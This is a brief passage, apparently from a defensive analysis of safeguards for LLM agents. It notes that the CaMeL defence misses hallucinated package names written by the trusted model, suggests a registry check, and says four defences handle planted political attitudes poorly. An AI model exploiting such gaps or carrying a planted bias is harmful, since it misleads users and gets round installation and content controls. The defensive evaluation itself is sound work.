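CaMeL doesn't stop an invented package, because the privileged model can write the package's name into its own program, which the interpreter trusts. A registry check before installation would cover that case, so it complements CaMeL. None of the four handles a planted attitude well when a user asks about a politician by name.
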